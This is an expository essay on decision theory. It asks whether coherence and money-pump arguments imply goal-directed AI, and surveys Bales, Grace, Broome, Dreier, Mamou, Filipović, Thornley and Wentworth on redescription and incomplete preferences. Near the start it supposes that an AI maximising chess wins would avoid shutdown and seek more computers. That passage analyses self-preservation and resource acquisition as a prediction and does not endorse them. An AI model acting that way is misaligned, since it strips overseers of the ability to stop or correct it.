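Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion using a series of trades. An agent trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences need not be cyclic, though they appear to be. It may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2 and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences don't form a cycle because an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 are different outcomes. Bales points out that the theory doesn't fix the utilities or the probabilities, so an observer can choose them to fit any behaviour.

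He concludes that the model predicts nothing until someone restricts the utility functions and probabilities an AI system could have. If a system gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many, we can expect it to avoid being shut down and to look for more computers to play on. Researchers might find plausible restrictions by studying present systems, if future ones descend from them, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. But relying on such restrictions means giving up the original hope of predicting the behaviour of advanced AI from almost no assumptions. Once researchers know what a system's goals are like, that knowledge may be more informative than expected utility theory itself.

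Ronny Fernandez similarly points out in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. He accepts that this is trivial, but argues that being worth modelling as a maximiser is not, and that the behaviour of an object worth modelling this way will seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it.

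Suppose an observer wants to record how a program chooses between each of the 4,950 pairs that can be made from 100 tickets. If the program ranks the tickets consistently, 100 scores are enough. For the original ticket program, a two-term formula is enough, and it also predicts choices among tickets nobody has seen yet. The menu-labelled function needs 9,900 numbers, two for each pair, and the observer can't fill in any of them until the program has chosen. Redescription therefore makes the threshold program coherent, but the resulting utility function neither shortens the record of its choices nor predicts new ones.

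Baccelli and Mongin use the Allais paradox to show that a redescription with some content can fail. Their version has an urn of 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky option | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky option | 500 | 0 | 0 |

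Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. But the two choices differ only in what balls 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those balls, so by expected utility theory those balls should not affect which option someone prefers. The usual redescription is that getting 0 on ball 11 brings regret in the first choice but not in the second. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that under such a scheme "no longer is zero the same as zero".

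Baccelli and Mongin consider measuring regret instead of only mentioning it in the description of an outcome. Regret on a given ball is the utility of the better option's prize on that ball minus the utility of the prize the agent got. For the safe option it is u(500) − u(100) on balls 1 to 10, for the risky option it is u(100) − u(0) on ball 11, and everywhere else it is zero. These regrets are the same in both choices, so an agent that minimises its greatest regret takes the safe option twice or the risky option twice. Disappointment, which compares what a ball paid with what the same option would have paid on other balls, can produce Allais's pattern. However, it does so by making the choice depend on the prize on balls 12 to 100, which violates the principle that the redescription was meant to save.

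The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to Baccelli and Mongin, would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function, much as Bales recommends. He allows that, to account for regret, it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule.

### Pressure on agents that already have goals

In the redescription argument, coherence is a property of behaviour alone. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that it also depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has. An observer may be able to invent preferences that would make the behaviour sensible, but the agent may not have them.

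Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes the upgrade was for. An observer could suppose the program wanted exactly this series of deals, or that it likes agreeing to things. But if its internal workings favour having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and weigh the three differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so. A developer who wants it to save money also has a reason to change it.

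The same reply applies to the threshold program, whose rule compares prices and durations and gives no value to picking a ticket from a particular menu. The menu-labelled function fits the program's choices but doesn't describe how the program makes them. Baccelli and Mongin quote the philosopher James Dreier making this point about people: even if an unusual preference would excuse someone's choices, that doesn't show they have it. For example, a guest who took the medium slice may have done so by mistake rather than out of politeness.

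Grace also objects that the redescription argument is only about what is logically possible. Coherence might make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without ruling any out. She pictures two parked cars. The couple in one are happy sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple stop arguing. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences is likely to change as it resolves them, and she expects it to resemble its earlier self. If it sometimes trades fifteen blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to trade more than ten, it may settle on twelve. It is unlikely to develop a passion for one exact sequence of trades, or an unrelated new desire. It would also pursue its preferences more effectively, since they would no longer conflict.

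She is guessing that this tendency exists, and admits that nobody knows how strong it is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still make the choices Allais described. AI Impacts, the research organisation that published her reply, accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

Shah largely agreed with her. He had argued against the step from being intelligent to having goals at all, while her argument concerns the step from having weak or conflicting goals to having strong ones. She thought the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals. That leaves open how strong the pressure is in systems with some goals, and whether a given AI system starts with enough of a goal for the pressure to act on.

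Ngo is less satisfied, because he thinks nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have preferences apart from its behaviour. In a footnote, Grace suggests that an internal feature might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across many circumstances, but this definition still depends on behaviour. Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game. Health points can be useful for deciding which patient to treat first, but they don't help someone design an artificial liver.

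This objection is weaker now than when he made it in 2021, because researchers can sometimes check a proposed preference against something other than the choices it was meant to explain. Gilg and colleagues did this with the internal quantity that drove Gemma-3-27B's choices. But that quantity changed when the model played a different character, so finding it doesn't settle whether two offers of the same task are the same option.

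### Counting only the features people care about

One way to give the charge of incoherence some content is to ignore details that nobody cares about, such as sunburn and television static. A reader of Ngo's post proposed a precise version, which groups together all the trajectories that no process shaping the agent, such as training or competition, is likely to distinguish, and treats each group as one outcome. Two robots that twitch in different random patterns then produce the same outcome, so no utility function over these outcomes can reward one pattern more than the other.

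Yudkowsky's point that training favours agents that don't pay to travel in circles gives some reason to expect agents to fit such a scheme.

Ngo objects that the theorems no longer support the claim once we restate it this way. "Sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" becomes a claim about outcomes sorted by the features humans consider important, leaving out features that extend over time, such as whether somebody reads a book every year. The theorems don't distinguish features in this way. They apply to preferences over any set of outcomes, including these coarse ones, but they give no reason to expect an AI system to have preferences over coarse outcomes rather than finer ones. That reason has to come from how people train and select the system.

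Choosing the list of features also takes care, as the auditor's mistake about refundable tickets showed.

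## The view that reasons or the agent's concerns decide which features count

To call an agent's choices incoherent, an observer has to decide which features make two options different. Some philosophers would count only the features that give someone a good reason to prefer one option to the other. Others would count whatever the agent cares about. Either rule has to exclude enough features that an observer can't excuse every choice by redescribing the options, but still allow redescriptions that seem sensible.

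In another of Sen's examples about politeness, a friend offers a guest two pieces of fruit and eats the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices form a cycle, but taking the big apple is rude only if it leaves the friend with the small one. An observer who records rudeness therefore counts taking the big apple over the small one and taking it over the orange as different options, so the choices don't form a cycle.

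The philosopher John Broome has a similar example about a man called Maurice, who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering.

| Maurice's choice | What he picks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

Maurice thinks of choosing Rome over mountaineering as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it. Staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If the observer splits "home" in two, the cycle disappears (≻ means "is preferred to"):

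home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that such cases are easy to construct. The agent only has to care about two or more features that conflict in some comparisons and not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who notices speed when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C. Broome would say that if the comparison changes how the buyer perceives a car, the description of the car should include that change. If it doesn't, the car is as desirable as before. In both cases he expects the buyer's preferences to be transitive.

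### Broome's appeal to good reasons

Splitting options can also make choices that seem senseless count as coherent. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a higher return on his shares. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He can remove the cycle in the same way as Maurice, by treating "Fiat when I could have had Renault" and "Fiat when I could have had Volkswagen" as different options.

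Broome raised this difficulty, now known as the emptiness problem, in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). If anyone may split options at will, transitivity forbids nothing, as the proof with menu labels showed. The problem is most serious for followers of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who wrote that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratch on their finger without going against reason. A moderate Humean holds that no single preference is irrational, but that a set of preferences can be irrational if they are inconsistent with one another. If the consistency conditions forbid nothing, moderate Humeans have no grounds for calling any preferences irrational.

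Broome offers two remedies:

- The principle of individuation: an observer should treat two outcomes as different if some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other, and as the same otherwise. Broome calls such a difference a justifier.
- The requirement of indifference: an observer may describe two outcomes as different, but if no justifier separates them, the agent must be indifferent between them.

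Suppose that the alternatives on offer make no difference to how good an investment Fiat is. Under the principle of individuation, there is then only one Fiat option, so Herb's preferences are cyclic. Under the requirement of indifference, there may be two Fiat options, but Herb must be indifferent between them. Transitivity, however, requires him to prefer the first to the second, because he prefers the first to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the second. Herb is therefore irrational either way. By contrast, Maurice may rationally prefer one way of staying at home to the other, provided it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down mountaineering, because the cowardly way is then worse.

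Broome argues that a Humean can accept neither remedy, because both imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves. If no justifier distinguishes two ways of staying at home, rationality forbids preferring one to the other, however well that preference fits with the agent's other preferences. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either allow any pattern of choices or give up their view. Gustafsson's defence of money pumps relied on a similar requirement of indifference.

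It is not always clear what counts as a justifier. Broome ties justifiers to goodness, so a fact counts if it makes an outcome better or worse. Filipović tests this by changing Maurice's story so that, if he stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Filipović thinks we can't tell whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in the relevant way until we decide whether Maurice may rationally treat the two ways of staying at home as different. But the justifier was supposed to settle that question. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. If it doesn't count, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a standard that requires him to ignore something he will feel.

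This objection is strongest when two outcomes differ only in how the agent feels about the alternatives. It is weaker when the difference is refundability, because a refundable ticket returns money to a traveller whose plans change, whatever else was on sale.

### Dreier's test of what the agent cares about

The philosopher James Dreier tried in 1996 to defend the moderate Humean view without appealing to a standard of good reasons. He would ask whether Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares how mountaineering relates to that particular alternative. If Maurice hasn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or has noticed and doesn't care, they are irrational. If he does care, he has a genuine preference between the two ways of staying at home.

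To check whether transitivity still rules anything out, Dreier uses what he calls non-practical preferences, which are preferences between options that nobody could ever choose between. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to home is mountaineering. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Since he ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, transitivity requires him to say yes. If he says no, his preferences are intransitive even after the option is split, so transitivity does still rule something out.

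Comparisons of this kind have a precedent in decision theory. Johanna Thoma notes in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that Savage's theory requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings you great happiness even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow.

Another philosopher, Mamou, gives two counterexamples to Dreier's test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She picks mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. She picks home over Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, but nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. She can therefore fail the test without seeming irrational. Alanis is like Mauricette except that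 she does have this preference, because avoiding homesickness in Rome is such a relief. She passes the test, but Mamou doubts that the preference explains or justifies her cycle of choices.

Dreier could reply that the test should split Rome into separate options in Mauricette's case, since Rome is the option that changes with the alternative. She would then pass if she preferred Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou expects this kind of reply and objects that agents would have to check every preference that might depend on the alternatives before they could claim to be rational. This would be demanding for someone choosing a holiday, but it may be less so for a program that can compare thousands of hypothetical options.

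Filipović objects that the test is too easy to pass. Herb could prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and have all the other non-practical preferences the test requires, yet still choose shares in a circle. One might answer that if Herb wants nothing but a high return, he doesn't care about the alternatives for their own sake, and his feelings about them are merely bad guides to returns. But this answer requires a way to find out what Herb cares about without relying on his preferences between options, practical or otherwise.

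### Properties, prospects and complete descriptions

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people desire the properties that options have, whereas decision theory starts from their attitudes to whole options, which he calls prospects. Suppose John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. Going out attracts him when described as seeing the film but repels him when described as disappointing his mother. Pettit thinks the properties, rather than the prospect, explain this.

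According to the resulting rule, as Thoma states it, an observer should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a quality that matters to the agent. Whether a quality matters to the agent can't be defined by the agent's preferences between outcomes. Dreier's rule, as she reads it, is more permissive, since it separates outcomes whenever the agent would strictly prefer one of them in some circumstances. Broome's and Pettit's rules may therefore describe outcomes more coarsely, and the conditions of expected utility theory rule out more when descriptions are coarser. Pettit relies on everyday psychology to identify the properties that move people, a step Mamou finds unsupported. Dietrich and List have since developed a formal theory in which preferences depend on the properties an agent perceives in each option.

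Mamou concludes that decision theory should not answer the question. Textbook descriptions of bets on the colour of a ball list only the money each bet pays, on the assumption that the reader doesn't care about the colour for its own sake. Mamou thinks every description of a decision depends on the assumption that it includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice has offered two descriptions, one with a single "home" and one with two, and at most one of them can be complete. His preferences are irrational if the description with one home is complete, but fine if he needs the one with two. Decision theory can be used to assess his preferences under each description, but not to determine which description is his. Mamou argues that it therefore neither permits nor forbids splitting options, and that the emptiness problem doesn't refute the moderate Humean.

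In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, most people chose the certain option. When it was between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, most took the gamble. The numbers of survivors and the probabilities are the same in both choices. Theorists who call this pattern inconsistent are again assuming that people care only about those numbers, and that "saved" means no more to them than "does not die".

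Decision theory can sometimes show that a description contains too much. For example, if the room is equally warm whichever bet you take, you can leave out the temperature even if you like being warm. But decision theory can't show that a description leaves out something you care about, so Mamou calls for a separate theory of how to describe decisions but does not supply one.

One possible way around the problem is a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey that gives the same recommendations however finely one describes the outcomes, provided the coarse outcomes have the right values. The value of staying at home is then an average of its two forms, weighted by how likely each is:

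V(home) = P(cowardly | home) × V(cowardly home) + P(not cowardly | home) × V(other home)

Suppose the two forms of staying at home are worth 0 and 10 to Maurice and are equally likely, so staying at home is worth 5 on average. If Rome is worth 7 and mountaineering 3, he ranks Rome above home and home above mountaineering, and his preferences don't form a cycle. But he wouldn't use this average in either of the choices that involve home, because each time he knows which form he will get. Someone still has to decide whether to include cowardice in the description of staying at home.

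Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* raises a related problem for the claim that splitting options can always restore consistency. If the finer options are only more detailed descriptions of the original ones, an agent's preferences over the two sets should match. Kim infers that someone with transitive preferences over the detailed options but cyclic preferences over the original ones is still incoherent. To be consistent, Maurice has to give up the claim that he prefers mountaineering to home as such.

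Filipović thinks Mamou's approach also excuses Herb, because Herb would include which shares were the alternative if asked to list everything relevant to him. The approach uses the agent's interests both to rank outcomes and to decide what counts as an outcome. If Herb ranks Fiat in two places, whatever leads him to do so also gives him grounds for treating it as two options. A theory of description could forbid this, but only by a standard other than his interests. On Filipović's account, every rule either accepts the agent's interests and excuses too much, or overrides them and needs a further theory to justify doing so.

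### Keeping the options coarse

Money pumps can't settle which rule is right, because a trader can still exploit Maurice after the split. Suppose he is booked to go mountaineering. He pays a little to switch to Rome, then a little more to stay at home. The trader then offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with his original trip and less money. His preferences were transitive throughout. Broome replies that this is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, since the last offer made staying at home worse after he had paid for it. Filipović answers that the trader used no secret knowledge, and that transitive preferences were supposed to protect people from this kind of loss.

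Broome's reply is a good defence of Maurice, who did nothing foolish at any step. But if the reply succeeds, avoiding such losses can't be the reason to have transitive preferences over finely described options. Filipović adds that a 2016 review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the conditions of rational choice found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped.

Filipović's own proposal is to stop distinguishing options by their alternatives. An option is something an agent can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was available. Under this rule there is only one way of staying at home, so Maurice's preferences are cyclic. Filipović accepts this and denies that rationality requires transitivity in every situation. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable and takes the first one he is offered, he never goes round the cycle. An option's history can still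 count, so $100 that you stole differs from $100 that someone gave you. The proposal is only a sketch and leaves open which ways of choosing suit which situations, but it gives clear answers about tickets. A refundable ticket and a non-refundable one are different options because a traveller can buy either whatever else is on sale, while "ticket A when the alternative was C" is not a separate option.

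### Whether the ticket program is at fault

The original ticket program gives the same score to two tickets with the same price and duration even if only one is refundable. Broome's principle counts these as different options, since a refund is a good reason to prefer one of them. But the program isn't incoherent, because Broome's remedies forbid unjustified preferences without requiring an agent to have every justified one. If an observer splits every ticket into a refundable and a non-refundable version, the program's scores still put all of them in one order, with ties.

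On this view, the program is wrong about how good the tickets are for the traveller. This is a failure of substantive rationality, if a program this simple can be rational or irrational at all. This diagnosis assumes that the reasons that matter are the traveller's, which is natural for a program that buys tickets on her behalf.

If the agent's own concerns decide, the program isn't at fault. Only price and duration affect its score, so its description contains everything relevant to it. Kim would also judge the program coherent, but for a different reason. He argues that people can't consider everything that matters to them, because even a plan for the weekend may have consequences for work, health and everyone they meet. He therefore requires coherence only over the features an agent has marked as relevant to the decision. Someone who decides to consider only cost when choosing a restaurant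 can coherently rank the cheaper meal higher, even though she also cares about speed. Kim regards this as a minimal kind of rationality that needs supplementing.

In his account, the agent's goal determines which features are relevant. If your goal is only to be on time for a meeting, it doesn't matter whether you arrive sweaty or missing a shoe. Whether the ticket program has marked the right features therefore depends on its goal. Price and duration are enough if the goal is to get the highest score, but not if the goal is to buy the ticket that suits the traveller best. The developer, rather than the program, chose between these goals by writing the formula, so criticism of the missing feature is better directed at the developer.

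Broome's principle doesn't remove the cycle in the choices of the program with the £15 threshold, since the alternative on offer doesn't make a ticket any better for the traveller. The program also fails Dreier's test, because it can't represent "ticket A when the alternative was C" and so can't prefer it to anything.

Some small models in *PriceBench* usually chose whichever hotel came earlier in the list, and the two views differ on whether such a model is consistent. By Broome's principle, a hotel is the same option in either position, because its position is no reason to stay there, so a model that changes its choice when the order changes is inconsistent. If the agent's concerns decide which features count, the model is consistent provided it cares about position, but nobody has shown whether it does.

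### What each answer needs from an AI system

To apply Broome's answer to an AI system, an observer needs a standard of good reasons that comes from outside the system. If the agent acts for someone, that person can provide much of the standard. The traveller can say that refunds matter and list order doesn't, and the observer can check the program against her answer without settling what makes a life go well. But she can't foresee every feature that might matter, and some of her wishes may be as odd as Herb's. The observer must then either overrule her or accept whatever she cares about, which applies the second answer to her instead of to the program. Filipović also notes that what counts as a good reason often depends on context. For example, people in different cultures may disagree about whether staying at home is cowardly. Two agents could then have the same preferences for the same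 reasons, but only one of them be rational.

The other answer depends on a fact about what the system cares about. An observer can read this from the ticket program's formula, but it is much harder to find out what people care about, and perhaps what language models care about. Kim describes an experiment in which students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. The experimenters also asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as the first job. Most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job to the second. Kim takes such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. If so, there may be no settled fact about how much the students cared about holidays, beyond the preferences they constructed in answering each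 question.

Observers could try to settle the matter by finding the simplest set of concerns that fits many of a system's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such a limit, which makes the content of an agent's preferences depend on a trade-off between simplicity and fit. This would count against attributing a separate concern to a system for every menu. But it wouldn't always identify a single answer. Aronowitz shows this in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* by comparing two accounts of one agent.

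Aronowitz's example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles when she sees that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less. In a model by Howes and colleagues, the diner has a fixed ranking of the dishes but only unreliable access to it. Seeing a similar but worse dish gives her a hint that the Xi'an noodles are quite good, so her choice changes even though her preferences stay the same. Aronowitz adapts a rival account by Icard so that it uses exactly the same mathematics. On this account, the diner's preferences are her tendencies to produce one ranking or another when she has to choose, not a hidden ranking that she is trying to read. Icard compares this to a box in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, though nothing inside the box represents the curve.

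The two accounts predict the same behaviour but disagree about what the diner prefers. Aronowitz argues that almost every theory of imperfectly rational agents has a rival like this that no experiment could distinguish from it. Her argument concerns agents in general, but the diner's switch closely resembles a result from Buchanan and Foster, who found that an inferior third asset changed how strongly a language model favoured one of the other two. On the first account, the model's preferences between those two assets could have stayed the same while its choices shifted, whereas on the second, its preferences depend on what else is on offer.

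## The view that an agent may lack a preference without being irrational

A diner who wavers between eggplant and noodles may have no ranking of the two dishes at all, rather than a hidden or changeable one. This would violate the completeness condition, which requires an agent to rank any two options or consider them equally good. Many decision theorists think this condition is too strong. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage, Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler all argued that rationality does not require complete preferences. An agent may leave two options unranked because their properties are unclear to it, because comparing them would take too much time or other resources, or because it has not listed all its options.

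Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can choose arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them. He is replying to the usual defence of completeness, which is that people have to choose something in the end. An indifferent agent weakly prefers A to B and B to A, whereas an agent with a preferential gap has neither weak preference. Either agent might toss a coin, so an observer who only sees it choose between A and B can't tell which kind it is.

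### The small-improvement test

When an agent prefers neither of two options, an observer can test whether the agent considers them equally good by improving one slightly. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie in which all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both, and neither tastes better. Someone then adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would also have been tastier than the sorbet. So the two were not equally tasty, even though neither was tastier than the other.

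Ignorance is a poor explanation of this case, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you. The result also doesn't depend on the improvement being too small to notice, since the cook can keep adding cream until the pie is clearly better than before. Chang concludes that the desserts are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Completeness still fails on her account, because neither dessert is at least as good as the other. Broome and others hold instead that it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that it would then always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which fails to explain why some choices are hard.

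Software can also lack a preference between two options. Suppose a version of the ticket program scores price and duration together as usual, but records carbon emissions separately and doesn't convert one measure into the other. This version prefers one ticket to another only if the first is at least as good on both the score and emissions, and better on at least one of them.

| | Price and duration | Usual score | Emissions |
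|---|---|---|---|
| Train | £100, 5 hours | −200 | 10 kg |
| Flight | £100, 3 hours | −160 | 90 kg |

The program prefers neither ticket. Taking £1 off the train raises its score to −199, so it is better than the full-price train but still not better than the flight. The program would prefer the train if it were £40 cheaper, because the scores would then be equal and the train's emissions lower. No discount on the flight would make the program prefer it, because the flight would still emit just as much carbon.

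### What a £1 discount does

A program may fail to rank two tickets for other reasons, and a £1 discount affects each case differently.

| Reason | Example | Effect of taking £1 off one ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Three hours for £100 and two hours for £120 both score −160 | The program prefers the discounted ticket |
| Uncertainty about a recorded feature | Both tickets take three hours. One costs £100 and gives no refunds; the other costs £120 and has an even chance of being refundable | The program prefers the discounted ticket, but may change its mind after checking the terms |
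| Missing feature | Both tickets cost £100 and take three hours, but only one is refundable, which the program does not record | The program prefers the discounted ticket, even if it is the worse one for the traveller |
| Gap | The train and the flight | None |

In the second case, the program adds 40 for a refundable ticket, so an even chance of a refund adds 20 and both tickets score −160. Checking the terms then puts the £120 ticket £20 ahead or £20 behind, a far bigger change than the discount made. This assumes the program assigns a definite probability. A program that could only place the chance between 30% and 70% might have a genuine preferential gap between the tickets, and a £1 discount on one might not make the program prefer it.

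A missing feature produces an ordinary tie inside the program's model. If the non-refundable ticket costs £1 less, the program buys it and the traveller is £39 worse off. The small-improvement test therefore can't reveal a missing feature, because the program responds to the discount as it would if the tickets were equally good. To find the missing feature, someone has to ask the traveller or read the terms of sale.

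### The money pump for completeness

If an agent has a gap, a trader may be able to take money from it. Chang described this money pump in 1997 and Gustafsson later analysed it. The agent starts with A, which it prefers to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, but it has a gap between B and each of them. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may swap A for B. Since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus, it may then swap B for A-minus, which is worse than what it started with. The two-score program could lose £1 this way by swapping its train ticket for the flight and then paying £1 to get the train ticket back.

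The agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither, so it could refuse either one. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. An agent that follows this rule and has given up A for B will refuse A-minus, so no pump of this kind can leave it worse off.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to choose against its preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from the end. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A to reach two worse options. If the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, it may still lose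 money, but the cause is its ignorance rather than the gap in its preferences.

The rule makes a choice depend on an option that is no longer available, so it conflicts with separability, which Gustafsson's arguments assume. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, answers that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it clearly can. This defence is more convincing for gaps than for cycles, because an agent with a gap can stick to its plan without refusing anything it prefers.

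An agent that swaps only for something it prefers can also miss a sure gain. Suppose the trader offers to swap the agent's train ticket for the flight, and then the flight for the same train ticket plus £1. The agent refuses the first swap and misses the £1. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed a formal rule that prevents both mistakes. The agent looks ahead, discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest, except for any that is worse than an earlier alternative. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events affect which choices it will face. For an agent that makes a fresh plan at every step, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need that assumption for an agent that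 reasons backwards from the end.

### Gaps and gambles

Lotteries cause a different difficulty. Suppose the two-score program can also buy a ferry ticket that scores −185 and emits 55 kg. It does not rank the ferry against the train or the flight. But if a fair coin decides between the train and the flight, the average score is −180 and the average emissions are 50 kg, both better than the ferry's. A program that compares averages therefore prefers the coin toss to the ferry, even though it prefers neither the train nor the flight to the ferry.

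This violates the principle of Negative Dominance, on which an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The main theorem of *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) is that if an agent has gaps across a rich enough range of options, its preferences can't satisfy both this principle and the independence condition. The paper recommends giving up independence. Someone more attached to independence could take the theorem as a reason to distrust gaps, or decide that the coin toss is a good choice after all. The conflict counts against allowing gaps, though it doesn't involve a sure loss.

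### Hidden states and committees

The two-score program behaves like a committee of two members who can each veto a swap, one judging by price and duration and the other by emissions. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) showed that if an agent chooses among finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycle, an observer can represent it as a committee whose members must all agree. The observer gives each member a ranking of the options, chosen so that the committee approves a move from A to B exactly when the agent prefers B to A.

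Wentworth's example is a committee of two that acts as one agent. It likes both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza but keeps whichever it has. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom, so they can't agree to swap one for the other, though both would accept a pizza with both toppings. An observer could give either single-topping pizza the higher number without contradicting any of the agent's preferences. But either choice would suggest that the agent has a hidden ranking of the two, when it actually tends to keep the one it has.

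Committees can also represent choices that depend on the route an agent has taken. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. An observer who recorded her choices between the two cities but not her previous city would see her preference reverse. Wentworth splits New York into two internal states, one for each route. The traveller can't move directly from one state to the other, so she has no preference between them, and the reversal disappears.

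This is a form of redescription, and Wentworth allows an observer to add hidden states without knowing what they are. An observer with that much freedom can excuse as many choices as one who labels options with their menus. The method rules out more when the observer can identify the state independently. In a financial market, for instance, the distribution of wealth among traders affects which trades the market as a whole will make, so two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer because different traders have become rich.

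### Whether gaps close over time

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee is stable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that its members would do better to agree in advance to fill the gaps in its preferences. In their example, two people, John and David, share a pizza and occasionally get the chance to swap it for another. Each vetoes any swap to a pizza he likes less.

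| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. Giving up John's veto makes anchovy more common and giving up David's makes it less common, so they can choose probabilities that leave anchovy as common as before. Mushroom is then rarer and pepperoni more common, so both expect to be better off.

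The two people jointly prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no joint ranking of anchovy against either, which is the pattern the small-improvement test is meant to detect. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with this pattern has a reason to commit itself to further preferences until a utility function can represent them all. They offer the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. For example, the contract may fail if the two people disagree about which offers are likely. The two people are also short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, which is odd for people, though it might describe a short-sighted program whose designer plans ahead.

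Thornley replies that the gain comes from using a bad trading rule. An agent that can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni can accept the anchovy without filling any gap in its preferences, while an agent that can't see this never learns what it missed and so has no reason to change them. Wentworth objects that even a far-sighted agent rarely knows which offers are coming. Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain series of offers as a lottery and compare it with what it already has.

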